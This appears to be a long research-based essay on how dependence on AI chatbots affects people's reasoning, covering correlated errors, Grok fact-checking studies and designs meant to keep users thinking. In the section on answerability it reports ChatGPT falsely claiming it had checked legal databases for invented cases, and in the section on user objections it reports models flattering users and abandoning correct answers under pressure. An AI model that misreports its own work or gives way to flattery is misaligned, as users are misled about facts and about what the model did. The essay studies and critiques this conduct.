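10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

If five people judge a question independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five instead repeat the answer of one chatbot that is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so asking all five is no more reliable than asking one.

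Maya could also become far too confident. If "true" and "false" are equally likely at the start and five independent friends all say "true", the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If they are all repeating one chatbot's answer, the odds are 4 to 1. The two conversations might sound the same to her unless she asks her friends how they know.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. In the next table, each friend repeats the chatbot's answer on some questions, chosen at random, and works out the rest alone. The friends and the chatbot are each still right 80% of the time.

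| Chance that each friend repeats the chatbot | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2% |
| 25% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 85.7% |
| 75% | 81.1% |
| 100% | 80.0% |

When the friends use the chatbot for half their answers, the group has already lost about 60% of its advantage over a single adviser.

A friend who consults the chatbot can still help if he checks its answers. Suppose Tom repeats its answer 90% of the time when it is right but only 60% of the time when it is wrong. His agreement multiplies Maya's odds that the answer is right by 90/60, raising them from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1. If Tom loses the ability to check, or stops bothering, his agreement gives her no further evidence. So the erosion of one person's reasoning can also harm people who rely on that person, even if they never use AI.

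Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. If people chose a guru for his record, his large following is some evidence that he is reliable. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with a billion users is probably more useful than one with a hundred, but its popularity hardly helps Maya judge a single answer about immigration.

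Human advisers aren't fully independent either. Goldman says it is extremely common for people in the same field to be influenced by the same third expert. Newspapers print the same agency report, and Maya's friends may read the same newspaper. Real groups of people therefore often do worse than 94%, so AI and human advisers differ only in how correlated their errors are.

An accurate model can do better than an independent group. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, five friends who repeated its answers would do slightly better than the majority vote of five who worked alone and were each right 80% of the time. But the friends who repeated the chatbot would all be wrong on 50 questions in every 1,000. The friends who worked alone would all be wrong on about one question in 3,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), so at least one of them would almost always have the right answer and could object.

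Using several chatbots helps only if they make different mistakes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in 2026 by asking three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about claims it was about to debunk. Its published list covers 33 claims on which at least one model made a major error before the fact-check came out. On eight, at least three models were wrong. Four models said an AI-generated image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real. On other claims, only one model was wrong.

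Full Fact doesn't say how many claims it tested, so the list doesn't give an error rate or show how closely the errors are correlated. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its public website consistently debunked the same claims. Still, the list shows that a second or third chatbot catches some mistakes and repeats others.

The calculation applies to disputed facts. If Maya asked her five friends whether the country should admit more immigrants, she couldn't count their errors. But if all five repeated the same chatbot, she would still lose the chance to hear more than one set of considerations.

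### Answerability, hidden workings and ownership

A chatbot loses nothing when it is wrong, because it can't pay a fine or feel ashamed. Magnus recounts a 2023 case in which a court fined two American lawyers who had cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked the legal databases. It had no way of doing so then, though current chatbots can search for sources.

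That is a difference in kind between a chatbot and a person, but it may not make relying on AI different in kind, because a chatbot's maker can still lose customers or lawsuits. The pressure on companies is uneven, since OpenAI and Google responded when Full Fact asked about its findings and X did not. But newspaper columnists who mislead their readers often get away with it too.

The workings of both AI and human experts are hidden, and the difference is mostly one of degree. Magnus says that even if he knew every detail of a chatbot's design, he couldn't form a sensible expectation of how likely its answers were to be true. A patient couldn't judge her doctor's answers any better from a complete scan of the doctor's brain. But she has a lifetime's experience of how people go wrong, and knows that they get tired, protect their friends and exaggerate.

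Chatbots' mistakes are less familiar than experts' mistakes. Full Fact found that Grok falsely attributed a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Asked again after the fact-check appeared, Grok corrected the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. A journalist who had just read an article about Mamdani would be unlikely to make that mistake. People may learn to expect such errors, though the errors will change with each new model. But researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times with one word changed, which they can't do with a doctor.

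Owners have always slanted newspapers, but AI lets owners slant what they publish faster and with fewer people. According to PolitiFact, Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". The results went into Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia whose articles often carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". Rewriting a million articles by hand would have taken a great many editors, some of whom might have refused or told a reporter.

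A politically slanted chatbot can also influence people who don't share its slant. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, both built from GPT-5.1. The first searched outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the second searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The 705 American participants rated how far they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. Their trust moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when its slant was far from their own politics. Their trust also moved significantly when the chatbot was wrong or couldn't decide.

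The chatbot's politics mattered only when a true headline was far from a person's own politics. In that case, a politically distant chatbot raised trust in the headline less than a moderate chatbot did. The study compared ratings before and after the conversations, so some of the change could come from thinking about a headline twice. Fact-checks by people also work across party lines, and wrong ones also mislead. So the experiments suggest that chatbots have much the same influence as human fact-checkers, and a company can now choose the direction of that influence.

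### What happens when the user objects

People often learn how sure an expert is by disagreeing with her. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond to disagreement. They wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law, politics and religion. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each answer, a simulated user objected, for example by saying "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". The combinations of question, objection and strength of wording gave 2,310 scenarios, which produced 32,340 replies across the 14 models.

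The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. Their tone was far more accommodating. They apologised, praised the user or agreed that the user had a point in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim, so a user who takes an apology to mean that the answer has changed will usually be wrong.

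About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, and the objections contained no new evidence, so a good adviser would nearly always have kept the first answer. The right response is less clear when a model had given advice, because an objection might reasonably prompt more caution.

Human experts also give in to pressure. Some doctors, for example, prescribe antibiotics to patients who insist on them. The share of replies in which a model dropped its claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. AI and human experts therefore differ only in how readily they give in, and for AI that depends on how a company trains its model.

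The study's objections came from templates, and each conversation ended after one objection, so the results don't show what happens when a user keeps arguing. An AI model labelled the replies. When two people labelled a sample of 100, they agreed on what had happened to the original claim only 69% of the time, though much of their disagreement was about how far the reply had softened it.

### Every subject, at any hour

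A good doctor asked about constitutional law will say she doesn't know, but chatbots answer questions on almost everything. This makes it hard to apply Lange's rule that people should defer only within the domain where a system has proved reliable. Someone who has had twenty good answers about cooking and tax may trust the next one, about immigration, only because it came from the same chatbot.

Alnasser and colleagues found that, after an objection, models referred users to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice, but in only about 14% on politics and 15% on religion. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that politics and religion have no single recognised expert to recommend. Unfortunately, these are also the topics on which users have most reason to look for other views.

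AI covers more subjects than any person has known, but encyclopaedias and newspapers cover nearly as many, so its range is a difference of degree. Its constant availability is also a difference of degree, but it may matter more for people's reasoning because a delay gives them time to think. A parent who has to wait a week to ask a teacher about the evidence on phone bans may look at a study in the meantime. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, points out that X users can question Grok without leaving the page.

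### Where AI is the better adviser

A chatbot's availability also lets people ask it more questions than most experts would tolerate. A parent can ask thirty questions about one study, including some she would be embarrassed to ask a professor. He et al. note that a fact-checker's label usually gives readers little more than "true" or "false", and that finding out more takes extra work. A chatbot can supply evidence and explanations on request.

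Hardwig argues that a layperson with an objection may have to take an expert's word that it is no good. Chatbots weaken this argument, because she can raise the objection with one, ask what is wrong with it and keep asking until she understands the reply. But if the chatbot tells her 85% of the time that she has made a good point, she may think her objection was better than it was.

A chatbot will also argue either side. Goldman's layperson could compare experts only if she happened to see them debate, whereas anyone can now stage a debate between the best cases for and against a rent cap. Lawyers already argue whichever side hires them, but few people could afford to hire two out of curiosity. The debate is useful for finding considerations but much less useful for deciding who is right, since a chatbot that can argue well for both conclusions gives no evidence for either by doing so.

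### Grok as a fact-checker

X is the best place to see how people use an AI adviser in practice, because their questions and Grok's answers are public. The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which has been revised several times. The most recent revision, in September 2026, changed the title to *Fact-checking using AI* and added two authors. The latest figures below come from that revision, as reported by Wack and Warren.

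| | Earlier version | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| How often Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| How often the fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The earlier version reported that Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with each other. In the latest version, the gap is only 1.4 points. With 188 posts, the figure for Grok could easily be off by seven points either way, so Grok may be somewhat better or worse than another fact-checker. Professionals agree with one another on just 59% of ratings, so even an excellent new colleague might not agree with them much more often. Grok's 58% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean it is right only 58% of the time. Many of these posts evidently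 involve contested questions.

The remaining results come from the earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post "true" and the other "false", so at least one of them must have been wrong. A user who asked both about one of these posts would have known that something was wrong, which is some reassurance about correlated error.

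People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People seem to treat Grok much as they treat a newspaper with a known political slant, which suggests that they are applying Goldman's test of interests, or perhaps just siding with their party.

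Grok users have less information for checking where an answer came from because Grok usually doesn't name a source, as Wack and Warren found. Without one, a user can't tell whether Grok and a friend who agrees with it are relying on the same article. Objecting may help, since Grok 4.1 named a source in about 62% of its replies to an objection in tests by Alnasser and colleagues, though those conversations did not take place on X.

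So far, most people don't seem to consult Grok habitually. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X, in spring 2025. About 18% were requests to verify something, and 37% were requests for other information. In this sample, 76.8% of users asked only one question and 1.5% asked five or more. These figures probably understate repeated use, because the sample was drawn at random from Grok's replies, and someone who asked ten questions might appear in it only once. Many people were also trying out a new feature.

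Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply from Grok had only 44 views. Community Notes, X's other system for checking posts, shows a volunteer's note to everyone who sees the post if contributors who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Half of the notes that met this condition took more than 21 hours to appear, while Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request. Wack and Warren found a visible note on only 3.3% of the posts that people had asked Grok about.

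Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes, which is slower. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch to predict what would have happened to Community Notes without it. Over the next three months, Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than they had predicted. Three months is a short period to base a prediction on, so something else may have caused part of the shortfall.

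A decline in human checking would probably also make AI verdicts worse. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, found that Grok missed manipulated material but was sometimes right because it cited human fact-checkers. Full Fact saw the same dependence when every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real corrected itself after Full Fact published its article.

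### The strongest case on each side

The strongest case for a difference in kind is that people judge experts by signs that are hard to fake, and with AI those signs can appear without the knowledge they used to indicate. It takes years to learn to write like a physicist, and most people who manage it have learned physics along the way, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Similarly, when five people agree, at least some of them have usually thought about the question, but a million people can repeat a chatbot's answer without any of them having thought about it. Being more careful doesn't help a layperson much if the signs she checks no longer indicate knowledge. The problem is worst on contested questions, where she has no track record to check instead.

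One argument against a difference in kind is that dependence on a human expert can have most of the features that worry people about AI. In a hypothetical remote village in 1700, the priest is the only person who can read, and he advises people on scripture, illness and the law. His bishop can tell him what to preach, and when two villagers agree about something, they have probably heard the same sermon. He writes and speaks better than anyone they know, whether or not his medical advice is right. The villagers' position improved once they had other sources, such as newspapers, rival churches and doctors, and could read.

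This second case seems stronger for someone who uses a chatbot alongside other sources, because she can notice when they disagree and ask why. It gets weaker as those sources shut down or start repeating answers from the same few models. If she then checks Grok's answer against a newspaper, an encyclopaedia and a friend, all three may have got their answers from Grok.

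## Which ways of using AI keep people reasoning for themselves

Even people with plenty of independent sources have to decide when to use a chatbot and what to ask it for. Researchers and companies have proposed many designs and habits that might keep people thinking. Each one needs to be tested on how well people do while they have the AI and how well they do afterwards without it. A design can improve people's performance while they have the AI but not afterwards, as the tutoring version of GPT-4 did in the Turkish trial. Researchers have tested most proposals only while people had the AI.

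### Showing people how they rely on the AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested both. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems, then took a test of six new ones without AI. Most had an AI assistant during practice, which gave the full answer whenever they explicitly asked for it and otherwise gave only guidance.

After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written message that described what they had asked the assistant for, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. It didn't tell them how much help to request. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

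| Group | People | Practice score | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 78% | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, AI users who got feedback asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% for those who got no feedback. Feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a full answer by 0.47 (95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). On the test, users who got feedback scored about 65.5%, compared with 60% for those who didn't, a difference of a third of a question. Feedback multiplied the odds of a correct test answer by 1.51 (95% interval 0.98 to 2.33).

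Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested each in one direction only, which gave *p* = 0.026 for requests and 0.030 for test scores. The more common two-sided test would double both values, putting them just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result is promising, but a second experiment could easily fail to replicate it.

People who got feedback did about as well on the test as the control group, who never had AI, and about ten points better during practice. But the feedback may not have had much harm to prevent, because the AI-only group scored just three points below the control group, which could easily be chance. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, perhaps because they had to ask for it explicitly.

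The drop in answer requests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Among people with the AI, those who asked for full answers on 10 percentage points more of the problems had 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. Even if asking for answers caused that entire difference, a 5-point drop in requests would raise the odds by only about 20%. The messages may also have made people think harder about the problems they did themselves, or the estimated benefit may be too high.

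The points worked less well. People who earned them used the assistant less overall, but they didn't ask for significantly fewer full answers, and their test scores were no better. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points discouraged people from using the AI without helping them judge when it would be useful.

Everyone took the test straight after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. It also covered only fractions. A similar message for contested questions might read, "You've asked me for a verdict on six local measures this month and haven't opened a source on any of them." It could be wrong, because the chatbot has no record of whether the user read a newspaper or argued with a neighbour first.

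### Two AIs on opposite sides

Another approach is to have AIs argue both sides of a question and let people judge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as a claim that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants gave a judgement and a confidence level before and after each session.

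| Participants | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before single adviser | Correct after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7 among sceptics, mainly because the single adviser talked so many people with mainstream views out of correct answers. When the adviser argued for the wrong side, those who had started out right stayed right in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. However, the overall difference between the groups could be chance (*p* = 0.13), and so could debate's lead among sceptics.

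Debate also left people with a better idea of how sure to be. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the single adviser. The single-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

A real chatbot is usually right more than half the time on factual questions, and that matters a great deal here. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for the truth, and in 37% when it didn't. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that was right a share *q* of the time, their accuracy would be:

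0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

This reaches 70%, the figure for debate, when *q* is about 0.7. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 79% right, more than with debate. Debate therefore looks most useful when people have little idea how reliable a single adviser would be, which is often the case on contested questions.

The claims in this experiment had known answers, since the researchers took them from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Nobody tested the participants later without AI, so we don't know whether watching debates made them better at thinking of objections themselves.

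### When the AI is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI that was right 75% of the time and told people it was usually right. Their 192 participants each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone gave an initial answer and then questioned GPT-3.5 freely. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

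People who read both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but their gain from using the AI was not significantly larger. They would have got 75% by accepting the AI's answer every time. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, but that result came from an unplanned analysis. People who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), probably because the other group trusted the AI more confidently and it was usually right.

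In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had far more time. For each of 48 questions, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People with it got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

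People also became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that people treated evidence for any one of the AI's statements as evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a chatbot says that a town has 300 holiday lets and that banning them would cut rents. A reader who confirms the number of lets has learned nothing about whether a ban would cut rents, but may trust the whole answer more.

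Ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost all of the 106. The group was tiny and the researchers recruited it separately, so its results show little about the effect of AI. Neither experiment tested people later without AI.

### Answering before the AI does

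Participants in all these sessions had stated their own view before hearing from the AI, and many still followed the AI when it was wrong. Stating a view first is the best known of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think at the moment they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time.

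In the forcing designs, people either chose before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. In the simpler designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The scores below are for picking the right ingredient to replace.

| Design | All questions | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
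| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing people to think recovered 19 of the 41 points that they lost when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so that gain alone should have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points, but the score rose by only 1. People probably did about 5 points worse when the AI was right, which suggests that added effort can make them reject good advice as well as bad, though a difference of that size could be chance.

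The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Most of the benefit went to people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, and they liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the simpler ones. Everyone had the AI's suggestions when their answers counted, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone got better at judging meals alone.

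*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two later experiments, with 264 and 210 people, that tested a gentler version in which participants saw only part of the AI's explanation. They followed wrong suggestions less than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the full one. In Zhi and colleagues' polluted-town experiment, people who started alone and got the chatbot late wrote good essays if they had enough time.

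Studying alone first doesn't always help, either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students a textbook to prepare for an economics exam. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, and others only after reading alone for ten minutes. Overall, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. According to the headline of a summary by 190researchblog, *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the gain came from the version without the wait.

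The best evidence on both people's own decision-making skills and their accuracy when using AI comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. On school phone bans, such an AI might say, "You may be giving the ban credit for the rise in marks, but the same schools also hired more teachers." In an experiment with 628 people, those who got these explanations became better at deciding alone than those who got ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. On a contested question, though, the AI could mistake a reasonable difference in values for a misconception.

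### Asking instead of telling

An AI can also phrase its explanation as a question. Suppose someone argues, "Rents fell after the town banned holiday lets, so the ban lowered rents." The AI could ask, "If rents fell after the ban, does it follow that the ban lowered them?" instead of pointing out that rents might have fallen for another reason.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested AI feedback with 204 people who judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. People spotted flawed statements better when the AI asked them questions than when they got explanations from an AI that was always correct, or no feedback at all. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions also made people want to check other sources.

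The task suits contested questions because people on either side can make a valid or an invalid argument. But if people improved only on flawed statements, they may have become more suspicious of all statements rather than better at telling valid ones from flawed ones. The experiment also tested people's judgement only while they could see the questions, so it doesn't show whether they later asked such questions themselves. Rani and colleagues provide the closest evidence on lasting effects, a tentative link between guiding questions and better unaided judgement.

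Microsoft now includes the technique in its design guidance. Its page on *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a newer writing tool that analyses the logic of a draft and asks the writer questions about particular steps. One early user liked that it "let me think for myself", while others found that it asked about points they had already covered. In 87% of cases, the tool correctly judged whether an argument was valid, so about one in eight of its judgements could prompt a misguided question. Nobody has yet tested whether using the tool helps people argue better when they later work without it.

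### Study modes and AI tutors

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), it takes students through problems step by step, using questions matched to their goals and skill. Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic offers a learning mode in Claude. Claude's version asks follow-up questions and encourages reflection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*.

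At launch, study mode was ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI accepted that this would cause some inconsistency and mistakes, and said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. A student could also leave the mode and ask ordinary ChatGPT for the answer.

AI companies have run most of the direct tests themselves. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. It calls the early results encouraging but says the analysis is still under way. The trial of Gemini's guided learning in Sierra Leone found a clear gain on tests without AI, but Google's own LearnLM team took part. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK trial of LearnLM in which human tutors supervised the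 AI's sessions, so pupils didn't use it alone.

The largest independent trial had discouraging results, though it tested a university's own AI tutor rather than one of these commercial modes. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised access among 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, a less certain estimate (*p* < 0.10). The students may have dropped other useful activities once they had the tutor.

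Jing Liu, who led that trial, also worked on a study that found tentative evidence that a small amount of mathematics practice with an AI might help struggling middle schoolers (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). An AI tutor can help when it adds practice to a pupil's week, even if it would do harm by replacing a seminar.

Reviews of the wider evidence give some reason for optimism about AI tools designed to tutor. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers. Pupils did better while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it. Tools that guided pupils through steps looked more promising than general chatbots. By November, an update from AI Hub for Education, also titled *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), covered 52 causal studies,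 including five new ones in US schools. It still warned against applying the results to US schools in general.

Teaching people to reason may complement giving them a better tool. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment that researchers at Bocconi University ran with OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 students worked on a real-world assignment. ChatGPT made their work better and more coherent, while an exercise in causal reasoning improved it in a different way. The experiment measured the quality of that work, but not how well students reasoned on a new assignment without ChatGPT.

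### Why people may not use them

A design that makes people think helps only those who keep using it. In the meal experiment, when the AI's suggestions were wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the expert Riva says that professionals in medicine or law may accept the extra mental effort, but consumers typically abandon systems that demand it. People who dislike effort are also less likely to choose a study mode, and in Maier and colleagues' experiment they asked for full answers most often.

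People may also stop noticing that a question is open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could consult an AI almost never declined to answer, even when money depended on being right, and that AI advice nearly doubled their confidence. On a contested question, "I don't know" is sometimes the most reasonable answer, and Hardwig recommended it to laypeople when experts disagree.

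Maier and colleagues cite research in which refusing to give answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. In other research they cite, students found ways around the restrictions. Feedback avoids these problems because people can still get the answer.

AI companies have reasons to make answers easy to get. Liu and colleagues, who ran the fraction and reading experiments, describe current AI as optimised for instant, complete answers. While Maier and colleagues were building their assistant, the underlying model tended to give full solutions nobody had asked for. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), the team behind ChatGPT admits that students can use the standard version as an "answer machine". Customers can see at once whether an answer is useful, but they may never find out that they have become worse at working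 out answers themselves. In Anthropic's data, users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement. A company that changed its chatbot to raise those ratings could make it more likely to undermine users' judgement.

### A voter and a disputed measure

People can change how they use AI without waiting for a company to change its product. In an invented example, Rosa has to vote on Measure C, which would ban holiday lets in her town. The town has 10,000 rented homes and 300 holiday lets.

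Rosa first writes down her view: "Yes, because the ban will free up flats and slow rent rises." She gives a 70% chance that, over the following two years, rents will rise more slowly than in the next town. She keeps this forecast separate from her vote, which also depends on how much she values homes for residents over income from tourists. She also writes that she would change her mind if she saw evidence that few of the flats would go to tenants.

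She then asks a chatbot for the strongest case against the measure, with sources, and tells it not to recommend a vote. It replies that when a similar town banned holiday lets, only 10% of the flats went to long-term tenants. At that rate, Measure C would add 30 rented homes, or 0.3%. It also says cafés would lose customers in summer.

Rosa has time to check only one source. She picks the study behind the 10% because that figure could change her mind. Confirming the number of holiday lets would be easier but would tell her little. She finds that the chatbot's figure was accurate but misleading, because 10% was the share after six months and it had reached 40% after two years. That would mean 120 more rented homes, or 1.2%.

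Rosa had assumed that nearly all 300 flats would go to tenants. She judges that a number as low as 120 is twice as likely if the ban won't slow rent rises as if it will. Her odds that it will were 7 to 3 and are now 7 to 6, so her forecast falls from 70% to about 54%. The factor of two is a rough judgement, but writing it down lets her see how much depends on it. She still plans to vote yes, because she thinks 120 homes for residents are worth some lost trade even if rents don't change.

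The next day, without her phone, she explains this to a neighbour who owns a holiday flat. He asks why the town shouldn't tax the flats instead of banning them. She can't answer, so she has found a gap she hadn't noticed while reading. She thinks about it for a few minutes, then goes back to the chatbot and asks for evidence on such taxes, not a verdict.

| Step | Evidence while people have AI | Evidence afterwards without AI |
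|---|---|---|
| Write a view and a confidence level | Forcing designs, including answering first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but didn't raise overall accuracy | None for this step on contested questions |
| Ask for the strongest opposing case | Debate beat an adviser that was right half the time. Arguments for both answers gave no clear overall gain when the AI was right 75% of the time | None |
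| Check one source | Mixed at best, since online research made people more confident in wrong AI answers | None |
| Revise the view and confidence | Debate improved confidence scores, but nobody tested written revision separately | None |
| Explain the result unaided | Not applicable | Indirect, from research on learning |

Indirect evidence for the last step comes from studies that Maier and colleagues cite, in which people remembered more after producing an answer themselves than after reading one. None of the experiments tested the five steps together. Choosing a source that could prove her wrong is a sensible response to the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found, but they didn't test that remedy.

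The routine might take Rosa 40 minutes per measure. If her ballot has twelve measures, she would need eight hours, so she will probably work through two or three herself and rely on other people or a chatbot for the rest.
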